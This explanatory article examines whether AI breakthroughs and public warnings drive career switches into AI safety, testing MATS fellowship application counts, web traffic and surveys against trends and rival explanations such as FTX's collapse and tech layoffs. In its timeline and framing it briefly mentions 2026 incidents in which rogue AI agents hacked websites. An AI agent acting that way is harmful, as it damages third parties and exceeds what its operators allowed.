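# Do AI breakthroughs trigger sudden career switches into AI safety?

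## What counts as a capability shock, and how to tell whether it caused a career switch

AI safety is a field of research, policy and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. In the 2000s it consisted of a handful of small organisations, but it now has its own training programmes, funders and job boards. Some people in the field say they entered it suddenly, dropping what they were doing after a new model came out or a famous scientist issued a warning. Whether such stories are typical matters to people who run programmes or award grants, because if they are, every large advance in AI will bring a wave of newcomers who need places.

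The claim that AI breakthroughs cause career switches is hard to check, because people entered AI safety before, during and after every major release, and the field was growing throughout. Someone who joined in spring 2023 and names ChatGPT as the reason may be right, but might have joined anyway, or may have switched after losing a job at a technology company the previous winter. A count of arrivals after a release doesn't distinguish these cases.

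### Defining the work and the shock

AI safety work means paid or full-time research, policy, advocacy or support work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, covers governance and policy, technical research, security, and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training others. Signing a letter or taking an evening course does not count, although either may come before a switch.

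A capability shock is a model release or demonstrated result that makes many people sharply raise their estimate of what AI can do, or how soon. Because the definition depends on what people believe, a release can qualify without a large technical advance. ChatGPT is the clearest example. OpenAI (2022) built it on a model that had finished training early that year, and the main change in November was that anyone could try such a system for free. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, which the company did not foresee. According to a news report that Willison (2023) quoted, employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

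People can also believe an AI model is more capable than the evidence supports. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI put its new model at around the 90th percentile on a simulated US bar exam, up from about the 10th for its previous model. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) reports that a later reanalysis by Martinez put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile among people taking the July exam and the 45th among qualified attorneys. Anyone who rethought their career in March 2023 because of the bar exam result was reacting to the 90th-percentile figure, so that is the figure that matters for explaining career moves.

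Besides releases, possible triggers include warning statements and incidents. A warning statement is a public letter or declaration about AI risk, and a prominent researcher's public resignation works in much the same way. An incident is an event in which an AI system does actual harm. These triggers probably have different effects, because a release shows what a system can do but leaves people to work out the danger, while a warning states the danger directly and carries the signers' authority. An incident may prompt people in a different profession to switch. After a run of rogue-agent incidents in 2026, for example, the obvious recruits were cybersecurity professionals, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) includes a new paid fellowship for senior people in that field.

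### The main shocks and warnings, 2020 to 2026

- May 2020: OpenAI researchers described GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns), ten times more than any earlier model of its type. It could attempt a new task from a few written examples, and human judges had difficulty telling its news articles from those written by people.
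- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, which put a conversational model in front of the general public.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4, with exam results far above those of the model behind ChatGPT.
- March 2023: In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter has 31,810 signatures.
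- Early May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) has Hinton's own explanation, which was a wish to speak about AI's dangers without weighing the effect on the company.
- 30 May 2023: Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It ranks the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".
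- Autumn 2025: The Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. It has 134,015, about four times the pause letter's total.
- September 2026: Three things came close together. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Gambling With Our Lives'* (2026), that advanced AI could threaten humanity by the end of the decade; Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credited the resignation with putting AI safety in the spotlight. And Forlini (2026), in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, reported on three months of incidents with rogue AI agents, some of which had hacked websites.
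- 20 November 2026: The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, described a proof of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day. General news outlets picked it up within days, Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) among them.

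These events happened so close together that their effects are hard to separate. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT, and all the events from ChatGPT to the extinction statement fall within six months, so yearly surveys can't distinguish one event from another and quarterly figures can do so only roughly. The dates are also imprecise. The pause letter is dated 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023) dates Bengio's signature to 29 March, a difference that matters when analysing daily web traffic. Nor were the events independent of each other. The *Timeline of AI safety*, a detailed public chronology of the field, describes the release of GPT-4 as a likely impetus for the pause letter. If so, anyone the letter influenced was also indirectly influenced by the release.

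### From shock to switch

Researchers who study working lives define a career shock as a disruptive event, at least partly outside a person's control, that makes them think deliberately about their career. It can be welcome or unwelcome, expected or unexpected. A redundancy announced months ahead is still a shock, since the person cannot stop it and does not know where it will lead. The concept grew out of dissatisfaction with theories in which people plan their careers and then carry out the plan. Researchers have since used it to study decisions such as leaving an employer or going to graduate school. A shock prompts thought but not always action, and any action may come much later. Shocks can also accumulate, so that a person ignores several and then responds to the next. Someone who credits GPT-4 with a change of career might not have switched without GPT-3 and ChatGPT before it.

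A capability shock is a public event, but whether it is also a career shock depends on the person. The same release can be a career shock for one engineer and merely interesting news for a colleague.

There are four stages between a capability shock and a lasting career change. The first is attention, when people read, search and listen. The second is application to a course, fellowship or job. The third is entry, when a programme or employer admits them and they begin AI safety work. The fourth is staying. Some people drop out at every stage, and conversion is the share who reach the next one. Evidence is scarcer for the later stages. Application counts are plentiful, but hardly any data link what triggered a person's move to how long they stayed.

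A surge at one stage of a career switch doesn't always lead to a surge at the next. If applications to a fellowship with 50 places double, it still admits 50 people. The shock may have changed who got in, perhaps for the better, without adding anyone to the field that year.

### Measuring the excess over trend

The basic test for cause is to compare what happened with what the earlier trend predicted:

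excess = observed − expected

Suppose a course drew 200, 260 and 338 applications in three successive rounds, then 600 in the round after a major release. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the release appears to have added 262 applications. But applications had been growing by 30 per cent a round, and at that rate the course would have received about 439 anyway, which leaves an excess of 161. Fitting a straight line to the three earlier rounds instead gives an expected figure of 404 and an excess of 196. Three rounds are too few to show which trend is right, so the estimate should be a range. An excess no larger than the ordinary variation between past rounds is not evidence that the release had an effect.

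Training programmes run once or twice a year and open for applications only briefly, as cleverhack points out, so interest builds up until the next window. Someone alarmed by ChatGPT in December 2022 may have found nothing open until spring, by which time GPT-4 was also out, so their application would look like a response to GPT-4. Comparing each round with the same round a year earlier helps, but it doesn't show which event prompted anyone to apply.

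The earlier trend may also include the effects of other shocks. Several striking systems appeared in April and May 2022, including the image generator DALL-E 2 and Google's language model PaLM, and the *Timeline of AI safety* notes that forecast dates for human-level AI moved earlier around then. If those releases had already increased applications, a trend line drawn through 2022 would be too steep, making the increase attributed to ChatGPT too small.

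### New, pulled forward or diverted

Even strong evidence that more people than expected switched careers after a shock doesn't show what the extra people would have done without it. There are three possibilities, and how much the shock mattered depends on which is true.

A new entrant is someone who would never have come to AI safety without the shock. If new entrants make up most of the excess, the field stays larger than the old trend predicts for as long as they remain.

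A pulled-forward switch is a move that the person would have made anyway, but later. When a shock pulls switches forward, entry rises above trend and then falls below it, because some of the later entrants have already arrived. Over enough years, the excess adds up to zero. Thirty people who arrive two years early still supply sixty additional years of work, which could matter a lot if the dangerous period is close, but a forecast of the field's eventual size should not count them as a gain. In practice, the dip below trend is difficult to see because the next shock tends to come first.

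A diverted entrant moves to AI safety from another cause, such as preventing pandemics or reducing global poverty. That cause loses a worker, so a funder who supports both gains less than the AI safety figures suggest. Applications in a neighbouring cause would otherwise be a good control for the test, but diversion distorts the comparison. If 50 people apply to AI safety instead of the neighbouring cause, AI safety applications rise by 50 while the control falls by 50, so the gap between them widens by 100, twice the number who moved.

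### Rival explanations for 2022 and 2023

The months around ChatGPT's release were unusual for reasons unrelated to any model. The largest disturbance inside the field was the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders funded a grant-making body called the Future Fund. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the Future Fund launched in February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million that year, and by the end of June it had made about 76 AI grants worth some $20 million. On 10 November, twenty days before ChatGPT came out, the fund's entire staff resigned, warning that many promised grants would probably go unpaid. The same day, Open Philanthropy, another major funder, temporarily paused its grants for work on the long-term future.

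FTX's collapse reduced entry into AI safety but increased funding applications. People who wanted to do AI safety work found less money for it, so a 2023 headcount would understate ChatGPT's effect. Grantees who had lost their funding had to look elsewhere, and within days Open Philanthropy invited them to apply. Some of that winter's applicants were therefore already in the field, and counting them as newcomers would overstate ChatGPT's effect.

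Technology companies were also laying off staff that winter. This would raise both applications and entry, especially among software engineers, so an analyst who ignored it would overestimate ChatGPT's effect. If layoffs contributed, a higher share of applicants should be out of work, and applications to causes unrelated to AI should show a similar rise. Layoffs and a release can also both contribute to one person's switch. An engineer may be free to move because of a layoff and choose AI safety because of a release, in which case neither would have been enough alone.

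Larger programmes raise intake whether or not anyone's views have changed. New programmes and course listings also attract some applications simply by existing; a mentoring scheme appeared a week before ChatGPT, and a website listing training courses followed in January 2023. The share of applicants admitted helps to distinguish growth in demand from growth in places, since it falls when applications jump and places stay fixed, and rises when places grow faster than applications. More advertising also raises attention and applications, and probably lowers the admitted share because it reaches people with less interest or preparation, but its effect should follow the dates of campaigns rather than AI releases.

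Expansion and advertising are hard to treat as rival explanations, though, because a shock can cause them. Growth that a programme had budgeted for before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 cannot be an effect of ChatGPT, so it belongs in the expected figure. But the shock may have caused career switches by prompting later decisions to expand. In 2023, for example, the British government set up a taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute, as part of a wider official effort to catch up with AI. Subtracting the jobs it created, on the grounds that they reflect more places rather than more interest, would remove part of the effect being studied.

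## Web traffic, applications and admissions before and after each release

Web traffic should react to a release first, because people can visit a website the day they become curious but may have to wait for a programme to open. LessWrong, a discussion forum that hosted much of the early writing on AI risk, had such a surge in early 2023. That April, its moderators wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many new users seemed to be joining mainly to discuss AI. They thought this shift had been going on for a few years but had become "much more extreme in the past few months". According to Google Analytics figures from the same period, the site's traffic was twice its level a year earlier.

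The team was worried enough to make the site harder to join. Moderators would have to approve new users' comments before they appeared, and a first post about AI would have to meet a higher standard than one on most other subjects because the site was getting so many AI posts from new users.

A doubling over the year to April 2023 can't be attributed to any one of that year's releases and warnings, and some of the new arrivals were hostile. After Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, wrote about AI in *Time* magazine, a number of people came to the site to tell regular users that they were a doomsday cult. Some people who had used the site for years without posting also began to post, because the subject felt urgent. A count of new accounts doesn't include them, although they were probably closer to changing jobs than most newcomers.

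Only a small share of a traffic surge is likely to turn into applications. Even sympathetic newcomers had a lot to learn. A moderator suggested that people whose posts about AI fell short do about 16 hours of background reading and another four of serious thought before trying again. The moderator expected some people to object that this was a lot of work, though 20 hours is very little compared with changing careers.

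Visits to 80,000 Hours, a leading careers site for the field, should be a better guide, since people go there to think about their careers. Its figures for 2023, the year of GPT-4 and the extinction statement, are much flatter. The site had around 2 million visitors that year. When the organisation asked for donations in late 2023, a reader pointed out that its staff had grown by about 35 per cent while only one of its main measures, clicks through to job vacancies, had moved much. 80,000 Hours replied that the biggest predictor of time spent on its website over the past couple of years seemed to be its marketing budget, which it had raised substantially in 2022 but not by much in 2023.

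That comparison has some problems. A change to the site's cookie banner in 2023 distorted its growth figures, and 80,000 Hours believed its audience had grown faster elsewhere, through its newsletter and a video on AI. The number of advising calls is a poor measure of demand because it depended on staff. A manager left, the team put more effort into headhunting, and it made fewer calls than it had hoped. In its review of 2021 and 2022, 80,000 Hours had also said that its efforts to get more people to apply for advice seemed to be hitting diminishing returns, but nearly all of that period came before ChatGPT.

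80,000 Hours put less staff time into its job board in 2023, but use of the board still grew from quarter to quarter. That growth looks more like real demand than the result of promotion, although a longer list of vacancies would also increase use.

### Applications to the MATS fellowship

The best evidence on whether attention turned into applications comes from MATS, a fellowship in which newcomers spend two to three months on a research project with an experienced researcher as their mentor. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), who worked on the programme, counted 461 applicants for summer 2023, and MATS counted 429 for the following winter. The later counts are all of "completed applications" and come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026).

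The summer 2022 figure of roughly 95 applicants is an estimate, based on the 31 fellows in MATS's first full-scale programme and its 33 per cent acceptance rate. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the series.

| Cohort | When people applied | Applicants | Mentors | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | before ChatGPT | about 95 | 7 | 31 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 24 September to 24 October 2022 | – | – | 57 |
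| Summer 2023 | 8 April to 7 May 2023 | 461 | 15 | 69, of whom 60 reached the research phase |
| Winter 2023–24 | deadlines 10 and 17 November 2023 | 429 | 20 to 23 | 63 |
| Summer 2024 | first cut-off 10 March 2024 | 1,184 | 40 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | from 21 September 2024 | 878 | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 19 March to 18 April 2025 | 1,454 | – | about 100 |
| Winter 2025–26 | – | 1,296 | – | – |
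| Summer 2026 | 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026 | 2,210 | about 100 | 126 offers |
| Autumn 2026 | 12 May to 7 June 2026 | – | – | – |

The worst gap is the missing applicant count for winter 2022–23. MATS (2022) closed applications for that round on 24 October, five weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the count would be the natural baseline for everything that followed. For autumn 2026, MATS expected at least as many applicants as in the summer. The deadline passed in June, so even a full count could not show any effect of the rogue-agent incidents and the Anthropic resignation reported in September, or of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

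### The first round after GPT-4

MATS (2023) opened the summer 2023 round 25 days after GPT-4's release and closed it about three weeks before the extinction statement. People alarmed by ChatGPT or GPT-4 could apply, so a quick effect should appear in this round. Applications rose almost fivefold from the estimate for the previous summer, the largest proportional rise in the table.

Summer 2022 is a poor baseline, though, because it was MATS's first open round and had seven mentors, against 15 a year later. Applicants choose particular mentors to work with, so each extra mentor gives more people a reason to apply. If applications had grown in line with the number of mentors, about 200 people would have applied in 2023, roughly 260 fewer than did. Some of that excess must be the ordinary growth of a young programme. The excess is still the strongest sign in the MATS figures that ChatGPT and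 GPT-4 had a quick effect, but it depends on one estimated number.

Money also drew people to the field before ChatGPT. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, recalled on the podcast Into AI Safety that in the summer of 2022, with FTX money in circulation, funding was easy to get and crowds came to the San Francisco Bay Area. Very few of them found jobs, and Kidd thought they had come about two years too early.

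While its summer 2023 round was still open, MATS reported that it had "yet to see a massive influx of applicants" from a Twitter post and a mention on the YouTube and TikTok channels of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Staff had advertised this round more widely than before and expected weaker applicants on average as a result. MATS's report covers only people who came through the advertising, and many applicants may have been waiting for the deadline. Even so, if GPT-4 had made large numbers of ordinary viewers ready to change career, a mention on a popular channel within two months of its release should have reached some of them.

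### More applicants, about the same number of places

MATS accepted 69 of the 461 applicants, or 15 per cent, for a month of online training. Two mentors then cut their groups further, and 60 people went on to the research phase, 50 in person in Berkeley and the rest remotely. Afterwards, 33 people applied for an extension of several months, and MATS accepted 25. Acceptance rates varied by mentor from 31 per cent to zero, the latter because no application met that mentor's standard.

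Rocket and colleagues considered mentors' time the main limit on the size of the cohort. They said limited funding also forced MATS to ration places among mentors, some of whom would have taken more people.

MATS's intake grew from 57 fellows in the last round before ChatGPT to 63 in the first round after the extinction statement. For that later round, in winter 2023–24, MATS cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, after many former fellows said in a survey that they would have come for less. The saving made room for about 18 more people. Without it, the intake would have fallen to about 45, despite near-constant news coverage of AI that year.

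Many of the people admitted were already moving towards the field. When MATS asked its summer 2023 fellows what they might have done without the programme, half mentioned doing research on their own, 46 per cent independent study and 41 per cent a job at a technology company (they could give more than one answer). In the winter cohort, 24 per cent would probably have been doing alignment research, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend, without a mentor, and another 13 per cent with one. ChatGPT may still have prompted some of them to start a few months before they applied, but they were hardly switching careers just before the deadline.

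The entry requirements made that unlikely anyway. MATS described its ideal applicant for summer 2023 as someone who knew as much about the field as a graduate of an introductory alignment course and had done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, though it encouraged others to apply too. A software engineer who first took AI risk seriously on 14 March, when GPT-4 came out, would have had less than eight weeks to catch up.

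### Why applications jumped a year later

Winter 2023–24 was the first round to open after the extinction statement. It drew 429 applicants, 7 per cent fewer than the summer round, but winter rounds tend to be smaller. The next two winter rounds drew 26 and 11 per cent fewer applicants than the summers before them. On that pattern, winter 2023–24 should have drawn between 340 and 410 applicants, about 20 to 90 fewer than it did. The lower stipend may have put off a few applicants (MATS heard of one), and Constellation, an AI safety office in Berkeley, may have drawn others away with the two programmes it ran that winter.

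The number of applicants rose 157 per cent between summer 2023 and summer 2024, to 1,184. It rose another 23 per cent the next summer and 52 per cent the summer after that. GPT-4 had been out for almost exactly a year by the first cut-off for the 2024 round.

The simplest explanation is that MATS had grown. According to *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (mic, 2024), applicants could choose from 40 mentors, whereas the previous summer's applicants had 15. There were therefore 31 applicants per mentor in 2023 and 30 in 2024, so demand barely changed by this measure.

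MATS also went from a single one-month application window in 2023 to accepting applications on a rolling basis, with people who applied by 10 March 2024 going into the first batch. A longer application period would raise the total even if interest were constant.

People may also have reacted to ChatGPT and GPT-4 with a delay. Someone who became alarmed in spring 2023, then took a course and did a first research project, might well have been ready to apply about a year later. 80,000 Hours estimates that people change their plans one to four years after the main year in which they use its services. If the same lag applies to people who first looked into AI safety in 2023, they would switch careers between 2024 and 2027, and the small numbers from 2023 would be a poor guide to the eventual effect.

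If a backlog of such people had built up, applicants per mentor should have risen, unless MATS happened to expand at the same rate. So the evidence favours expansion as the immediate cause. But MATS could add mentors only because researchers offered their time and funders paid for the places. Kidd recalled that MATS's largest funder was more sceptical in the early days, and that funding became easier to get after "everyone just woke up to the nearness of AGI", meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Kidd did not say which event prompted this change. If it was ChatGPT or GPT-4, the releases may have raised applications mainly by making funders more willing to pay for expansion, with a delay of a year or so while MATS raised money and recruited mentors.

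Between summer 2024 and winter 2025–26, the share of MATS applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20 to 28 per cent, and the share whose highest level was a bachelor's degree fell from 44 to 35 per cent. MATS describes the opposite trend in its commentary, towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications, but its table does not support that. The table does show only 8 per cent at doctoral level for summer 2026, but the shares for that round add up to just 75 per cent. If most of the missing quarter had doctorates, the doctoral share did not fall.

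Multiplying the shares by the totals gives about 155 more doctoral-level applicants in summer 2025 than in summer 2024 and about 100 more with master's degrees, while the number with only a bachelor's degree hardly changed. The first two groups account for nearly all of the 270 extra applicants. They had already spent years on some subject, as a career switcher would have. But some were presumably machine-learning researchers for whom AI safety had become an ordinary specialism, which is a much smaller change of direction. MATS also found that students remained a fairly steady share of applicants, where it could measure this, whereas a rush of people leaving jobs would have lowered that share.

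### Testing the figures against a trend

Testing for an excess over trend requires data from several rounds before the shock, but the only such figure for MATS is an estimate for summer 2022. The result therefore depends on which trend is assumed. A straight line through about 95 applicants in 2022 and 461 in 2023 implies roughly 830 for summer 2024, which is about 350 too few. Constant percentage growth implies more than 2,200, which is over 1,000 too many. Nobody would have forecast another fivefold rise, but the gap between these results shows why a new programme's growth is weak evidence about anything outside it.

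Summer 2026 has three earlier summers behind it, so the test is a little more informative there:

| Trend from summers 2023 to 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Excess (actual count 2,210) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the most recent rate, 23 per cent | about 1,785 | +425 |
| Straight line | about 2,025 | +185 |
| Growth at the two-year average rate, 78 per cent | about 2,580 | –370 |

On these figures, applications in 2026 might have been well above or well below trend. The 2025 and 2026 summer rounds also closed only nine months apart, on 18 April 2025 and 18 January 2026, which further complicates the comparison.

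A bigger problem is that MATS seems to have counted applicants differently in the two years. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent of the people who sent in the first form and about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. The 1,454 were probably people who completed every stage, because 7 per cent of 1,454 is about 100, which fits the size of the cohort. If those 100 were 4.3 per cent of the people who sent in the first form, around 2,300 people sent it in.

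The summer 2026 figure, by contrast, is a count of first forms, which MATS says should take an hour or two. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) puts the number at 2,203 after removing seven duplicates. The like-for-like comparison is therefore between about 2,300 in 2025 and 2,203 in 2026. Because the percentages are rounded, the 2025 figure could be from about 2,200 to 2,550, but no figure in that range would make 2,203 a rise of 52 per cent. The apparent rise may come entirely from the change in what MATS counted.

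Admission rates fit this reading. MATS made 126 offers in summer 2026, or 5.7 per cent of the 2,203 first-stage applications, up from 4.3 per cent the year before, so offers grew faster than applications. The round was also open to interests that MATS had barely catered for in 2023, when it was still only planning to support mentors in AI governance. A policy and strategy track was chosen by 445 applicants and a technical governance track by 373, with some choosing both. About 520 applicants did not choose the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models and was by far the most popular.

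If applications were flat, the warning statement of autumn 2025 had no visible effect on the next MATS round. The extinction statement had at most a small effect. MATS requires more preparation than most programmes, so people whom a statement has only just persuaded are less likely to apply. But these are two of the best-known warnings of the period, and if many qualified people had been waiting for such a prompt, applications should have risen noticeably in at least one of the rounds.

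In September 2025, *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) reported that applications to MATS were growing by 70 per cent a year, and Kidd asked whether AI safety as a whole was growing at that rate. The figure is about right as an average, but most of the growth came in a single jump in 2024. Kidd's later essay, *AI safety undervalues founders*, suggests that the field was growing more slowly than applications. It puts annual growth at 1.8 times for fellowship applications, 2.2 times for applications from would-be mentors, and only 1.25 times for researchers working in the field.

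### Other programmes, and the missing evidence on GPT-3

Only scattered figures are available for other programmes, with no series comparable to the one for MATS. Kidd passed on a figure from Josh Landes that applications to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory online courses on AI safety, were growing by 4.7 times a year, far faster than applications to MATS. This is consistent with an effect from AI news, which should increase applications to a course people can take from home more than applications to a full-time fellowship. However, a single growth rate can't be matched to any particular release, and it may partly reflect BlueDot's own promotion.

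BlueDot could still be a useful early indicator. Kidd recommends its course to people who want to apply to MATS. If the course's new students go on to research, MATS applications should rise a year or two after BlueDot's did. If MATS applications don't rise, most of the growth at BlueDot came from people who went no further than a course.

In late 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million for research on making superhuman AI systems safe. Academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI was actively looking for people who had never worked on it, so the program could have been a good test of how many researchers would move into the field if someone paid them. The announcement contains no count of newcomers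 because it came before any applications. Such a count would reflect the effect of the money as well as that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it could include people who added a safety project to an existing laboratory without necessarily changing career.

Counts from before and after each release would be just as useful from ARENA (a training course in technical skills), AI Safety Camp and SPAR (part-time research programmes), and the Long-Term Future Fund (which makes grants to individuals). They would show whether 2024 was an exceptional year for the whole field or only for MATS. Without them, the MATS jump is better evidence about MATS than about the public's reaction to AI.

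A comparison with applications outside AI safety would also help. The Brussels Times' *Record-breaking demand for EU research fellowships as competition soars* (2026) reported that a record 21,627 people had applied that year for the European Union's postdoctoral fellowships, which are not specific to AI safety. The causes of that record, which might include a shortage of academic jobs or the ease of writing a proposal with AI, could also have raised applications to AI safety programmes.

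There is almost nothing to measure for GPT-3, which came out in May 2020, before MATS existed. The MATS pilot had five participants, whom the organisers picked from an introductory reading course, and the programme first took open applications in 2022. The only hint of an effect is the LessWrong moderators' impression that their new users had been shifting towards AI for "the past few years" before 2023. GPT-3 may have contributed to that shift, but so may many other things. Because there was hardly anywhere to apply when GPT-3 came out, application figures can't confirm or refute the accounts of people who say it changed their plans.

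### Motives, repeat applicants and AI-written applications

Application counts do not show why people applied. MATS alumni have gone on to companies such as Anthropic, so the fellowship also attracts people who mainly want a job at a leading AI company. A new model can draw more of these applicants without alarming anyone, because it makes the companies look like better places to work. MATS asks about motivation on its first form. Counting how many applicants in each round mentioned a particular release or warning would provide better evidence on triggers than the totals in this section, although applicants have a reason to present their motives well.

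The totals also count some people more than once. Only seven people applied twice within the summer 2026 round, but repeat applications matter more across rounds. MATS's analysts distinguish returning applicants from first-timers, so each year's total includes some people MATS had turned down before. The overlap across programmes is probably larger. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd advised would-be fellows to apply to other programmes as well and named seven. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, described applying for AI safety positions for several months in 2026, mostly without success. Each programme counts such a person separately. If the average applicant went from two applications a year to four, the field's total would double even if the number of applicants stayed the same.

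When a programme rejects 19 out of 20 applicants, many of those rejected will reapply or apply elsewhere, so a shortage of places can by itself keep application figures rising for years after the original shock.

Finally, better AI models make applications quicker and easier to write. In 2023, MATS applicants had to answer questions that the programme warned could be quite hard, and it accepted that this would discourage some promising people. By 2026, the first step was a general form. With a capable chatbot, someone can fill in a form like that in much less than the intended hour or two and send versions of it to several programmes. A model release can therefore raise application counts without changing anyone's beliefs about AI, and anyone comparing the counts before and after the release would mistake this rise for a capability shock.

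MATS has some protection at later stages. Kidd said its coding tests detect the use of AI, though MATS was considering tests that would allow AI. In the summer 2026 round, a language model also screened the first forms and removed people who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, but 90 per cent passed, so either few applications were worthless or the screen was easy to pass. After that, 804 people reached the stage of applying to individual mentors, and mentors ranked 189 of them as people they might take. AI-written forms can't easily inflate the number ranked. That number also depends on how many mentors there are, but the number ranked per mentor, tracked over several rounds, would be a better measure of how a release affects the supply of serious candidates than the number of forms.

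## Surveys of entrants and counts of the AI safety workforce

Survey respondents can explain directly why they came to AI safety, which application counts can't show. If model releases and warnings brought in a large share of the people now working in AI safety, many of them should give those as reasons. But few surveys have covered people's reasons for joining. Most cover which friend, book or organisation introduced people to a subject, which arguments persuade them, or what help they need next.

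### Surveys about routes into the field

The longest series of surveys comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and from which many AI safety workers have come. Since 2014 its survey has asked people to pick one answer from a list of places where they first heard of the movement. *EA Survey 2022*, run at the end of that year, found that 22.6 per cent chose a personal contact, 13.5 per cent 80,000 Hours and 13.1 per cent a book, article or blog post. Two years later, with 2,078 respondents, the same three answers led with 17.9, 15.8 and 12.7 per cent. These figures show no sign that ChatGPT changed how people arrive, but the list doesn't include model releases. Someone who tried ChatGPT, grew worried and talked to a friend in the movement would probably choose "personal contact".

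Some respondents in 2024 also described in their own words how they first heard of the movement. Of the 65 who had first read about it in an article, six named an essay by the philosopher Peter Singer and three named coverage of FTX and its founder. So a public event can appear in these written answers, although this one brought in very few people.

The results also depend on who sees the survey. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024) invited anyone engaged with effective altruism "however loosely". The share of respondents who first heard of the movement through the blog Astral Codex Ten rose from 4.4 per cent in 2022 to 8.4 per cent in 2024, but the 2024 figure falls to 4.6 per cent if respondents the blog sent to the survey are excluded.

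In 2022, 80,000 Hours asked its own users which effective altruism resource had most influenced their careers. Unsurprisingly, 61 per cent chose 80,000 Hours, against 7 per cent for the Centre for Effective Altruism. That answer has become harder to interpret because 80,000 Hours shifted its main focus to advanced AI in early 2025. A user who looked up the site because of a new AI model and a user with no prior interest whom the site persuaded would both name 80,000 Hours.

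Surveys of AI safety researchers themselves come closer. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, questioned about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024, nearly all of whom they had found through LessWrong. Roughly 40 per cent had been involved for two years or more, so around 60 per cent had arrived since spring 2022. That looks like a surge, but ordinary growth and turnover could produce the same figure. If the field grows by a proportion *g* each year and a proportion *a* of its members leave, then:

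share with at least two years' involvement = ((1 − a) / (1 + g))²

Even without a surge, if the field grew by 25 per cent a year and a fifth of people left each year, the share would be (0.8 / 1.25)², or 41 per cent. The sample probably also leaned towards newcomers, because Berg and colleagues donated $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent, and two-fifths of the money went to AI Safety Camp, whose participants are often new to the field. The published results cover personality, politics and research opinions, but not what brought people into the field.

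Interview studies have mostly not addressed the question either. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023, the month of GPT-4's release, and February 2024. The standard questions covered how human-level AI might arrive, what to do about it and what mistakes the field had made. The interviewer also favoured senior people, who were unlikely to have entered the field that year. In another set of interviews, 11 researchers who had entered before ChatGPT did describe their routes into the field. Three credited Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and three credited writing by 80,000 Hours.

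*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* draws on two older surveys of people interested in the field. In one, from early 2021, respondents said what information they lacked, what would help them and why they were not working on AI safety. In the other, 61 people connected with an introductory course described their next steps; most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. The closest thing to a survey of triggers is a questionnaire with 70 respondents, mentioned only in a comment on the same analysis. The commenter summed it up as "what converted you", and its organisers offered to share the results privately. Even that survey was about arguments for AI risk, as was *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for which 111 AI experts reported how different arguments shifted their views. Someone who dismissed an argument in 2019 may find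 it persuasive in 2023, and a survey about arguments would not show what changed in between.

Asking current staff what triggered their switch would still give misleading answers. ChatGPT's release is easy to remember, so people may credit it with a decision they had half made already. The survey would also miss anyone who joined in 2023 and left in 2024. If people who join after a shock tend to leave sooner than others, it would understate how many the shock brought in.

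### What machine-learning researchers think

Machine learning researchers outside AI safety are the people best placed to switch into it, and several surveys have asked them how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. In 2016, just under half said "more" or "much more". *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) already put the share at 68 per cent, but cautions that part of the rise may come from different definitions of AI safety. The share was 69 per cent in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which surveyed researchers between June and August of that year, and 70 per cent in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), whose survey followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

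Nearly all of the increase therefore came before ChatGPT. The 2023 figure is based on 1,329 answers and has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the one-point rise since 2022 could be sampling error.

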